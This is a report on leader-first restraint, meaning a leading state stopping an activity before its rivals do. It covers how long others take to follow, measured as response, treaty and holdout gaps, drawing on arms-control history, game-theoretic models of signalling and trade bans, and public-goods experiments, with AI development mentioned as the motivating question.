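# Leader-first restraint and late accession to international regimes

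## What leader-first restraint means and how its gaps are measured

A leading state practices leader-first restraint when it stops testing a weapon, gives up an industrial product or outlaws a business practice at home while its main rivals remain free to carry on. States usually adopt such limits together, under rules that start for everyone at about the same time. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, more than two years before governments signed a treaty against them. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and most other exporting countries took about twenty years to do the same. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, a promise that Russia and China have not matched.

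The practical questions are how long the leader must wait for others to join, what leads them to join, and what the leader risks in the meantime. People now ask these questions about artificial intelligence because some proposals would have a leading country or company slow its AI development before its rivals agree to do the same. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre warn that military AI will be hard to control because the technology has many civilian uses, is still changing, and makes compliance difficult to verify.

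### Telling it apart from similar arrangements

Diplomats already use the term "unilateral initiative" for much of what leader-first restraint covers. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, applies the term to measures by which one state, or a group of states, reduces or eliminates weapons "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action from other States". The measure may be a declaration or a physical step, temporary or permanent. It counts whatever the motive, even if the government wants to save money or embarrass an adversary.

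Leader-first restraint is narrower than this because the state must be a leader in the activity. A country with no missiles gives up very little by promising not to test them. The concept is also wider, because the activity need not involve weapons. Many of the military cases are moratoria, which are declared halts without agreed inspection that a government can usually revoke.

A negotiated simultaneous limit differs from leader-first restraint because neither state has to go first. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, constrained both countries at once until it expired in February 2026. A conditional offer ("we stop if you stop") also creates no waiting period, since the state making the offer changes nothing until the other side accepts.

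Real announcements often mix leader-first restraint with conditional offers. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a halt to nuclear tests from 6 August to 1 January, and longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, until February 1987. Because he dropped the condition in practice, the case counts as leader-first restraint. Russia's missile moratorium of 2019 was closer to a conditional offer. The day after the United States formally announced that it was leaving the INF Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, notes that the United States showed no interest in discussing the idea until early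 2022, and that Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. The offer was less credible because the United States had accused Russia of already breaking the treaty.

A ban led by states that lack the weapon reverses the usual order. Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026). The nuclear powers were still outside the treaty when the conference finished, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties have given up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons and are waiting for the states with arsenals to follow. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the conference, is a partial exception because it dismantled its own nuclear weapons,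 though long before the treaty existed.

### Joining a treaty and keeping to it

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes signature subject to ratification as a sign that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process. Signing does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the later act by which the state consents to be bound, and the delay gives the government time to win approval and pass laws at home. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification but is for states that have not signed, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *glossary of select depositary terms*. The phrase "late accession" uses the word more loosely, to mean any joining well after the leader's restraint, including late ratification.

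Entry into force is the date on which a treaty begins to bind the states that have joined. Most multilateral treaties first require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require particular countries to be among them. A non-party is a state that the treaty does not bind, either because it never signed or because it signed but never ratified. The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* gives the general rule of international law, which is that agreements "neither harm nor benefit third parties". A treaty therefore cannot require a holdout to comply. Its rules can only govern how members deal with holdouts, but this gives members considerable power where they control a market.

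Legal membership is a poor guide to behaviour because it can overstate or understate a state's restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatories and 179 ratifications for the 1996 treaty as of September 2026. The treaty is still not in force because all 44 states on a specified list must ratify it first. Of these, the United States and China have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. India and Pakistan have each maintained a test moratorium since 1998, through repeated crises, without being bound by the treaty.

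The Soviet Union is the opposite case. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, was then beginning a massive expansion of its offensive programme. The convention did not formally bind Moscow until it entered into force in March 1975, but the programme continued for years after that. Syria belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention while Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its arsenal. Inspectors had been unable since 2014 to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and in 2026, with a new government's help, they found undeclared munitions, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The convention's members had suspended Syria's rights in 2021. They restored its vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's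 voting rights* (2026).

### Three gaps

Rivals can change their conduct and their legal commitments years apart, so this report uses three measures of delay instead of one. The response gap is the time from the leader's restraint to the first matching step by a main rival. The treaty gap starts at the same point and ends when a treaty on the same matter enters into force. The holdout gap ends when the last state that matters for the regime's purpose has joined.

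To see how they differ, suppose that only three countries, A, B and C, make a certain weapon, and that A is the largest producer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | A stops production |
| July 2003 | B, A's main rival, stops production without any treaty |
| January 2006 | A treaty banning the weapon opens, and A and B sign it |
| January 2009 | The treaty enters into force after 40 ratifications, including A's |
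| January 2011 | B ratifies |
| January 2021 | C accedes |

The response gap is three and a half years, the treaty gap nine years and the holdout gap 21 years. If a country with no factories joins in 2025, the holdout gap stays the same. If C had never joined, the holdout gap would be nearly 27 years in December 2026 and still open. An open gap should be included in any comparison as "at least" that many years, because leaving it out would make the average wait look shorter than it was. Entry into force can also reassure a leader too early, since the treaty in the table was in force for two years without binding B.

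The gaps need not come in this order, or close at all. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Gorbachev answered with similar measures after a response gap of about a week. The treaty gap has been open for 35 years because no treaty ever codified those cuts.

Applying the measures takes some judgement. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 but did not begin destroying its stocks until July 1971, so the choice of starting date changes every gap by about twenty months. The announcement is usually the better choice because it is what rivals can react to. A counteroffer does not close the response gap. Ronald Reagan answered Gorbachev's test halt by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, which did not match the halt. Secret programmes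 require separate measurements for legal commitment and actual conduct. The Soviet Union legally joined the ban on biological weapons within six years of Nixon's announcement, but its laboratories kept working on them in secret. The gaps also depend on which states are judged to matter. The test ban treaty explicitly lists 44 states whose ratification it requires, so any one of them can keep it out of force.

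### What brings others in

An inducement is anything that changes an outsider's reasons to join. The cheapest is the leader's example, since stopping first shows that a country can manage without the activity and that the leader's call for a ban is sincere. Money can pay for closing plants or replacing equipment, and technology can give the outsider a substitute it could not have developed alone.

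Other inducements make staying out less attractive. A non-party trade measure is a treaty rule that bars or limits trade in specified goods with states outside the treaty, so a holdout loses customers or suppliers. Through law enforcement, the leader's prosecutors can pursue foreign companies under the leader's own statute wherever they have jurisdiction, so those companies may already be subject to a rule their own government has not adopted. The bluntest inducement is the threat of sanctions or military force. An outsider often faces several inducements within a few years, which makes it difficult to tell which one led it to join.

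### What the leader risks meanwhile

Interval risks are the dangers a leader runs between its own restraint and that of the others.

- A rival may continue in secret. Unilateral measures typically lack agreed verification, as Bidgood and Revill point out, so the leader depends on its own satellites, sensors and spies. A treaty does not remove the worry. Republican senators who opposed the test ban in the 1990s argued that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected.
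- Breakout is a rapid return to the restrained activity, prepared while the restraint still held. A halt that leaves laboratories and staff in place makes it easier. Reagan's officials remembered that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had started a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They were determined "never to be taken in again", in the words of Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador in Moscow.
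- A new entrant may take up what the established powers have put down. North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests after the older nuclear powers had stopped.
- The leader may lose skills as its specialists retire, or lose market share as customers turn to foreign suppliers. Reagan complained in 1985 that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would leave the United States unable to catch up.
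- The leader may reverse itself, and so hand its rivals a reason to resume. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said that he had ordered nuclear testing to start again. Eleven months later the United States had carried out no test. Russia had threatened to resume as well, though, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned of reciprocal tests and an arms race, as reported by Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

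Restraint can also preserve a leader's advantage in skills. Experts cited in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) say that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. On that view, a halt protects the country that had learned the most before it began, provided the others observe it too. Whether restraint erodes or preserves a lead seems to depend on how far ahead the leader was when it stopped and whether its rivals stopped too.

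### Why the record can mislead

Leaders often give up capabilities they no longer need. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal, and the National Security Council had judged the "military retaliatory value" of the biological programme "not great". Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once weapons development or production has levelled off, though they caution that three American and Soviet cases cannot support a general rule. Lamberth and Scharre see a similar pattern in arms control as a whole, and conclude that it succeeds most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable". Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons but are far more useful to the states that own them. Governments have widely denounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of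 reach.

This creates a selection problem, because the activities that leaders have stopped first are not a fair sample of those they could have stopped. If the leader gave up little by stopping, the rival may have had little to give up too, and might have stopped without any example to follow. In 1991 both superpowers had just completed a round of nuclear modernisation, and the Soviet Union was desperately short of money. A quick Soviet reply would be likely in those conditions even if Bush's example had little influence. Some apparent restraint may also be involuntary. Stefanovich concedes that Russia's failure to deploy intermediate-range missiles before 2025 could reflect a lack of industrial capacity.

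A smaller bias may work in the opposite direction, because rivals discount restraint when the leader gives up nothing it still wants. Some people in Washington dismissed the Soviet test halt of 1985 as an empty gesture because they believed Moscow had already completed its tests. A leader that gave up something it plainly still wanted might be more convincing. But its rivals would probably want it too, so the easy cases are more likely to exaggerate the power of example than to understate it.

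The second problem is that a successful regime leaves behind a treaty, a secretariat and regular conferences, while an offer that nobody took up may leave only a press statement. A study that starts with a list of treaties and looks back for the state that moved first will find some leaders but miss the offers that led nowhere. The political scientist James Morrow avoided this by starting from conflicts instead, examining violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." However, restraint is harder in wartime than in peacetime, when rivals have more room to wait.

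Deciding which offers failed is also hard. The United States carried out more than twenty nuclear tests during Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987, so the initiative failed when judged by the response gap. Bidgood and Revill nonetheless credit it with helping to revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. Statistical studies can correct for some of this, but only if they include leaders nobody followed and activities no leader gave up.

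## What theory predicts when one state stops first

Successes are overrepresented in the record, and making predictions in advance gives some protection against that bias. Game theorists make these predictions by comparing what a rival gains by following the leader with what it gains by carrying on.

### The same first step in two games

Suppose two states both make a weapon, and each can either stop or continue. The table shows what the rival receives in each outcome, using figures from Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

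| Outcome | Rival's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Rival's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1 | 2 |
| Leader stops, rival continues | 2 | 1 |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 |
| Rival stops, leader continues | −1 | −1 |

If the leader stops and the rival can see that it has, the rival's response depends on its own preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 2 by continuing and 1 by matching, so it continues and leaves the leader with −1. In the assurance game, the rival gets 2 by matching and 1 by continuing, so it stops too.

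The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which they all prefer, but any hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit will do the same. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states wanting the same outcome can still fail to reach it, because each fears that the other has misunderstood, is unreliable or will change its mind under new leaders. With the figures above, a rival that must choose without seeing the leader's move should stop only if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to stop, and a visible first step by the leader removes much of that doubt.

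The leader rarely knows which game the rival is playing. If the leader has assurance payoffs and gives a probability t that the rival has them too, its expected payoff from going first is 2t − (1 − t), compared with 0 if both continue. Going first is therefore the better choice whenever t is above one third, so a leader can reasonably stop even when it thinks the rival will probably not follow. This threshold depends heavily on how much the leader loses if it is exploited. If the loss were 10 instead of 1, the leader would need to be more than 83 per cent confident that the rival has assurance payoffs.

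Jervis regards the harm a state would suffer if cheated as the strongest influence on whether it cooperates. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, while a vulnerable state has to assume the worst early. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters of the programme thought that if the Soviets built the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how much harm falling behind would do, and so about whether the country could safely wait.

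Repetition can sustain mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader will resume the activity as soon as it sees the rival continuing, the rival gets 2 once and then nothing, whereas matching the leader's restraint brings 1 in every period. The rival therefore does better by matching if it values the next period at more than half of the present one. This works only if the leader can detect the rival's activity and resume its own, so a leader facing a prisoner's dilemma should keep its restraint reversible. In an assurance game, the rival worries that the leader will start again, so it helps to make restraint hard to reverse.

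### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to go first without staking everything on one move. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. His rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from his book, amount to a procedure:

1. The leader announces a step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form.
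2. It means what it says, because both allies and enemies will soon notice if it does not.
3. It continues with such steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not reply at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
4. It varies the field and the place, using trade, science, law and culture as well as weapons, so that the rival cannot predict the next step.
5. It takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

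Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), says each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the leader, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary never responds, the leader can reverse the steps with little harm done. This is a little hard to reconcile with the rule about persisting without a reply, but the two are compatible if the leader persists with small steps and holds back the larger ones.

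GRIT suits an assurance game in which the two sides distrust each other. It is weaker against a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences, which could reciprocate small concessions until it was offered one large enough to be worth exploiting. Bidgood's 2021 article on the strategy cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT guarantees good behaviour once the stakes rise, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round. Osgood seems to have taken the problem seriously. According to Bidgood, the expanded criteria Osgood published in 1980 put much more weight on protecting the state that goes first.

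Admirers of GRIT often cite June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy halted American nuclear tests in the atmosphere and a treaty soon followed. Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that he knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in his papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech announcing the halt. The episode is evidence that governments sometimes behave as Osgood described, but weaker evidence that his method works when they apply it. Psychologists have tested the method more directly in laboratories.

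### Why giving up something useless persuades nobody

A leader's first step should persuade a rival that the leader is sincere only if an insincere state would be less likely to take it. Suppose the rival believes there is a 25 per cent chance that the leader sincerely wants mutual restraint. If the leader scraps an obsolete weapon, the estimate should stay at 25 per cent, because an aggressive state would have scrapped it too. If the leader instead gives up something that a sincere state would certainly surrender but an aggressive one would surrender only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 77 per cent.

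*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their statements costly. They can sink costs by paying at the outset, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word. Fearon was writing about threats and other commitments, and the distinction also applies to restraint. Demolishing a factory sinks a cost, while a public pledge ties a president's hands if voters or allies would punish the president for breaking it.

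*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more mechanisms. Instalment costs arise in the future whatever the rival does, like the sales a company loses each year after withdrawing a product. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. A firm bears roughly this kind of cost when it builds a plant for a safer substitute that will be profitable only if the old product stays off the market. In Quek's experiments, a low cost made a signal no more credible than a free statement for three of the four mechanisms, while a high cost made it much more credible. Reducible costs were the exception, increasing credibility even when they were low. A leader that makes only a token sacrifice will therefore probably not gain the trust it hopes for.

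A sacrifice large enough to convince the rival may also be large enough to endanger the leader. Offensive realists, who think that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, argue that steps both safe and convincing almost never exist. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues instead that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. Both kinds lose when the other side exploits them, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the other side.

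Kydd's model has two rounds, and in each both states choose simultaneously whether to hold back or compete. A security-seeking state has the assurance payoffs in the table above, an exploitative one has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and neither state knows the other's type. A weight multiplies the first-round payoffs, so at a weight of 0.2 the first round has one fifth the stakes of the second. If each state believes there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is a security seeker, and treats restraint in the first round as proof that it is, the expected payoffs are as follows.

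| Weight of first round | Exploitative state: competes at once | Exploitative state: pretends | Security seeker: competes | Security seeker: holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

When the first round has almost no weight, both kinds of state hold back, the exploitative one because it is waiting for a larger payoff later. The rival therefore can't tell from a state's restraint which kind it is. When the first round's weight is 2, both kinds compete, because even the security seeker finds the risk of holding back too great. At a weight of 0.8, only the security seeker holds back, so the rival can infer from restraint that the state is a security seeker.

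For any level of trust t below one half, the usable weights range from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t). This range always exists, which is Kydd's point against the offensive realists, but it narrows quickly as trust falls. At 25 per cent trust it runs from 0.5 to 1, and at 10 per cent only from 0.20 to 0.25. A government that can only guess how far its rival trusts it would need luck to choose a weight within so narrow a range. When Yoder and Haynes ran the game with real players, low initial trust harmed cooperation more than the theory predicts.

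### When the leader's cut lets others do less

So far the rival has either matched the leader's restraint or continued as before. With pollution it may do worse and relax its own efforts, because it already benefits from the leader's cut. Hoel (1991) analysed this case in *Global environmental problems*, and Brandt (2003) restates the model and its assumptions in *Unilateral actions*. In the model, two countries emit a pollutant that harms both, wherever it comes from. Each further unit of reduction brings a smaller benefit and costs more than the one before. Each country chooses the cut that is best for itself, given the other's cut, but the leader places extra value on reductions and so cuts more than narrow self-interest would suggest.

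In an invented example with two countries, a total cut of Q is worth 24Q − Q²/2 to each country, and a country's own cut of q costs it q². A self-interested country then does best by cutting (24 − r)/3, where r is the other country's cut.

| | Leader's cut | Rival's cut | Total cut | Leader's net gain | Rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts for itself | 6 | 6 | 12 | 180 | 180 |
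| Leader goes further alone | 9 | 5 | 14 | 157 | 213 |
| Equal deal by negotiation | 8 | 8 | 16 | 192 | 192 |

The leader cuts emissions by three more units, the rival cuts one fewer, and total cuts rise by only two. Under these assumptions the rival always offsets only part of the leader's extra cuts, so without negotiations the leader still reduces total emissions.

If the countries then negotiate, emissions can end up higher than if the leader had waited. Before the leader moved, an equal deal would have raised the rival's gain from 180 to 192. Afterwards the rival already has 213 and would lose by signing it. If the talks fail for that reason, the total cut is 14 instead of the 16 they might have agreed. The two might still strike some other bargain, but the leader would negotiate from a weaker position. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups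 to press their own government to cut alone.

The offset depends on the assumptions in Hoel's model. If each unit of reduction were worth as much as the one before, the rival would have no reason to reduce less in response, and the offset would disappear. Zagonari (1998) observes in *International Pollution Problems* that the model is also static, so nobody learns anything or develops cheaper technology over time. The model fits many weapons poorly, since a state that arms out of fear may need fewer weapons once the leader has disarmed. It may fit commerce better. When one exporting country forbids its companies to pay bribes, the contracts they lose go to competitors, who then have more reason to keep paying.

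Brandt's own objection is that Hoel's model assumes everyone knows what cuts cost. If governments are unsure, but costs are similar across countries, a government that has privately found them to be low can convince others by making a large cut. Nobody can check a mere claim that costs are low, but a country with high costs would not make a large cut. Others then learn that their own cuts would be cheap too. On this view, a leader that gives up something useless can still have some influence because it may show others that the thing is useless, even though it reveals little about its own intentions.

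Brandt also warns that the country that moves first will tend to be the one with the most optimistic forecast of how others will respond, and that this forecast is likely to be too high. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

### Starting with a few committed states

If a lone leader is in a weak position, a small group of willing states may do better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for admitting members in sequence, based on how much cooperation each wants. They start from a trade-off between how many states take part (breadth) and how much the rules demand of them (depth).

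If five states would accept cuts of at most 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2 per cent, a common rule that all five must agree on at the outset cannot exceed 2 per cent. If the three keenest begin alone, they can set the rule at 8 per cent and admit the others when they are ready to accept it. Gilligan (2004), who examines whether this trade-off between breadth and depth exists, illustrates it with the Treaty of Rome, through which six countries founded the European Economic Community. Including less enthusiastic states at the start would have produced a shallower treaty. Downs and colleagues tested their claims on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

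The argument does not explain why a state that would accept only 2 per cent at the beginning would later accept 8. The European founders could offer the benefits of their common market, which outsiders did not enjoy. Clean air gives outsiders no such reason to join, because they breathe it either way. Sequential admission and Hoel's model lead to opposite recommendations largely because they make different assumptions about whether outsiders miss the benefits. Starting alone can work for a club's founders if outsiders lose something by staying out, and a trade ban is one way to ensure that they do.

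### A trade ban and its tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett explained how a ban on trade with outsiders can change the game states play when deciding whether to join a treaty. In a simple example without the ban, ten equal states each decide whether to comply. A state that complies loses 4 but provides a benefit of 1 to every state, itself included. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. But by complying, a state loses 4 and gains only 1 for itself whatever the others do, so it always does better by staying out. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, and no state complies.

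If the members now ban trade with outsiders in the goods concerned, each member's payoff falls by 0.6 for every outsider, and each outsider's falls by 0.6 for every member. With k of the other nine states already in, a state that stays out gets k − 0.6k, and a state that joins gets (k + 1) − 4 − 0.6(9 − k). The gain from joining is therefore 1.2k − 8.4.

| Members among the other nine | Payoff outside | Payoff inside | Gain from joining |
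|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −6.8 | −7.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state gains from joining only when more than seven of the other nine have joined. Below that point members want to leave, and above it outsiders want to join, so the stable outcomes are a treaty with every state in it and no treaty at all.

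A leader that complies and imposes the ban alone ends up at −8.4. Of this loss, 5.4 comes from refusing trade with nine partners, each of which loses only one partner. The others are better off because each gains 1 from the leader's compliance and loses only 0.6 in trade. The next state would still lose 7.2 by joining. The leader would do better to comply without the ban, losing 3, and impose the ban once enough others have committed.

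Payments lower the tipping point. If every joiner receives 1.8, the gain from joining becomes 1.2k − 6.6, which is positive once six other states have joined. One of ten equal states could not finance this alone, because paying the other nine would cost 16.2 and universal compliance is worth only 6 to it. The money would have to come from a much richer leader or from several states together.

A minimum-participation clause, which sets the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect, deals with the same problem without making any state bear the obligations or the ban alone. Suppose the number is eight. The first seven states to ratify take on no obligations until an eighth does. The eighth state then gets 2.8 if it ratifies and 0 if it doesn't, and after it ratifies, both remaining states gain by joining. A clause set at six would bring the treaty into force too early, because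 each member would get −0.4 and no outsider would gain by joining. A clause set at ten would let any state block the treaty, which is the problem with the test ban treaty, since all 44 states on its list must ratify before it takes effect.

These calculations treat states as equals. In practice, a leader with a very large market might matter as much to an outsider as several ordinary states, and could bring the tipping point within reach much sooner. The members must also be willing to enforce the ban. With seven members and three outsiders, each member loses 1.8 by enforcing it, and an outsider that expects them to give up has little reason to join. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known treaty with such trade rules.

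Trade can also serve as a reward. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which freer trade can lead a country to join an environmental treaty, and making the trade deal conditional on joining leads the country to join sooner.

### What the case histories should show

Each of these mechanisms should leave traces in the dates and in the archives.

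| Mechanism | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | The rival matches soon, without payment or penalty | The rival carries on although it believes the leader has stopped |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival carries on, perhaps secretly, until inducements change its payoffs | The rival stops for good while continuing would still have paid |
| Costly signalling | Rivals respond more to sacrifices that hurt, and their internal papers show a changed view of the leader | Rivals respond just as readily when a leader discards something worthless |
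| Hoel's offset | The rival's production or sales rise after the leader's cut | The rival's activity stays level or falls |
| Sequential admission | Founders set strict rules and latecomers accept them | Members weaken the rules to let latecomers in |
| Trade-ban tipping | A few states join, then many within a short time, especially those that depend on the trade | Joining dates bear no relation to trade or to the number of members |

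A rival that stops soon after the leader may have been planning to stop anyway, so its plans from before the leader's announcement, where historians have found them, are better evidence than the speed of its response.

Bidgood and Revill expect a rival to reciprocate more readily when the leader's measure requires a real sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces. To build trust, they advise telling the rival privately before announcing the measure, so that the rival does not mistake it for propaganda. They drew these conditions mainly from the American renunciation of biological weapons, Gorbachev's test halt and the tactical nuclear cuts of 1991, so an independent test needs other cases. Chemical weapons, foreign bribery and ozone-depleting chemicals provide one, at least for the conditions about sacrifice and reversibility.

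Brandt's warning about optimistic leaders can also be tested wherever a government recorded how soon it expected others to follow. If he is right, the response gap should usually be longer than the leader forecast.

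## Experiments on leading by example

Historical cases cannot show what a rival would have done if the leader had not gone first. Experimenters can come closer to answering this, because they can have people play the same game with and without an appointed leader. If the followers behave differently in the two versions, the leader's example is the likely cause.

### One round of a public-goods game

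Most of these experiments use a public-goods game. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, put students in groups of four and gave each of them 25 tokens per round. Players could keep their tokens or put any number into a common pot, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 of a token to each of the four. A contributed token was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor. Each player earns 25 tokens if everyone keeps everything and 40 if everyone contributes everything. But a player gains 0.6 by keeping one more token, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players.

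In the leadership version, one player contributes first and the other three see the amount before choosing their own. The table shows what happens when the leader contributes everything and the followers match it to different degrees.

| Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 |

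Followers who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing, and a leader who expected this would also give nothing. A leader who does contribute breaks even if each follower gives half as much, and is worse off than if nobody had contributed if they give less.

### How much followers match

*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) used a game about pollution instead. Twelve groups of five people played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. In each round, every player divided 20 tokens between a dirty project and a clean one. A token in the dirty project paid its owner 0.7 but cost all five players 0.1 each, while a token in the clean project paid its owner 0.4. Each player earned 4 if everyone put all their tokens into the dirty project and 8 if everyone put them all into the clean one. The leaders worked for the experimenters,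 who had secretly told them to put no more than six tokens into the dirty project.

Followers who saw this example put 13 per cent less into the dirty project than players without a leader. The leaders benefited from that, but not enough to recover what they had given up. Players without a leader put in 17.4 tokens on average (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*), which would earn them about 4.5 each. If a leader cuts to 3 tokens and the followers cut by 13 per cent, the leader earns about 2.5 and each follower about 6.2, so the group as a whole gains.

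This experiment could not test Hoel's offset, because each token of pollution did the same harm however much there already was.

Ordinary players make less impressive leaders. In the 2000 report, nine groups played the same game with leaders who had no instructions. For every token the leader cut from its pollution, each follower cut 0.28 on average, below the 0.5 that leaders needed to break even. Over the whole game, leaders who faced the same costs as their followers polluted about as much as the followers did.

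In *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011) then tested whether an example has more influence when it costs the leader something. Nineteen groups of five students played ten rounds in which leaders had the same costs as followers, and ten in which restraint cost the leader nothing. In the first ten rounds, leaders for whom restraint was free put about 11 tokens into the dirty project, while those for whom it was costly put in about 15. But followers cut by only 0.08 of a token for each token the leader cut when restraint was free, compared with 0.20 when it was costly. Followers' average pollution was about the same in both cases.

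That gives some support to the prediction that a rival will respond more to a sacrifice that hurts the leader, though the mechanism may be different. Van der Heijden and Moxnes explain the result by fairness, since followers dislike being much better off than a leader who has made a sacrifice. Followers could respond this way without learning anything about the leader's intentions.

Very large sacrifices by leaders seem to add little. Instructed leaders in the 2003 study put only about 3 tokens into the dirty project, while ordinary leaders in the later study put in about 15, yet their followers put in 15.4 and 15.5 respectively. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that two nations going half way would probably achieve more than one going all the way. They also found that the leader's influence faded over the rounds.

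The stakes were very small. Students in the 2011 study earned about $15 for an hour, so a leader whom nobody followed lost a few dollars at most. A government that stands to lose an industry or a military advantage has much more reason not to go first, and its rivals have more to gain by exploiting its restraint.

### Leaders who know more than followers

Followers may also copy a leader because they think the leader is better informed. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated this motive from fairness in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in pairs that changed each round. Each could take 40 pence or choose a shared option that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. The leader always knew the amount. The experimenters varied whether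 the follower knew it and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

When followers did not know the amount, letting them see the leader's choice raised total contributions by 50 per cent. Followers copied 81 per cent of the leaders' contributions and 92 per cent of their refusals. Leaders earned an average of £11.70 over the session instead of £10.10, and followers earned £12.30 instead of £10.40.

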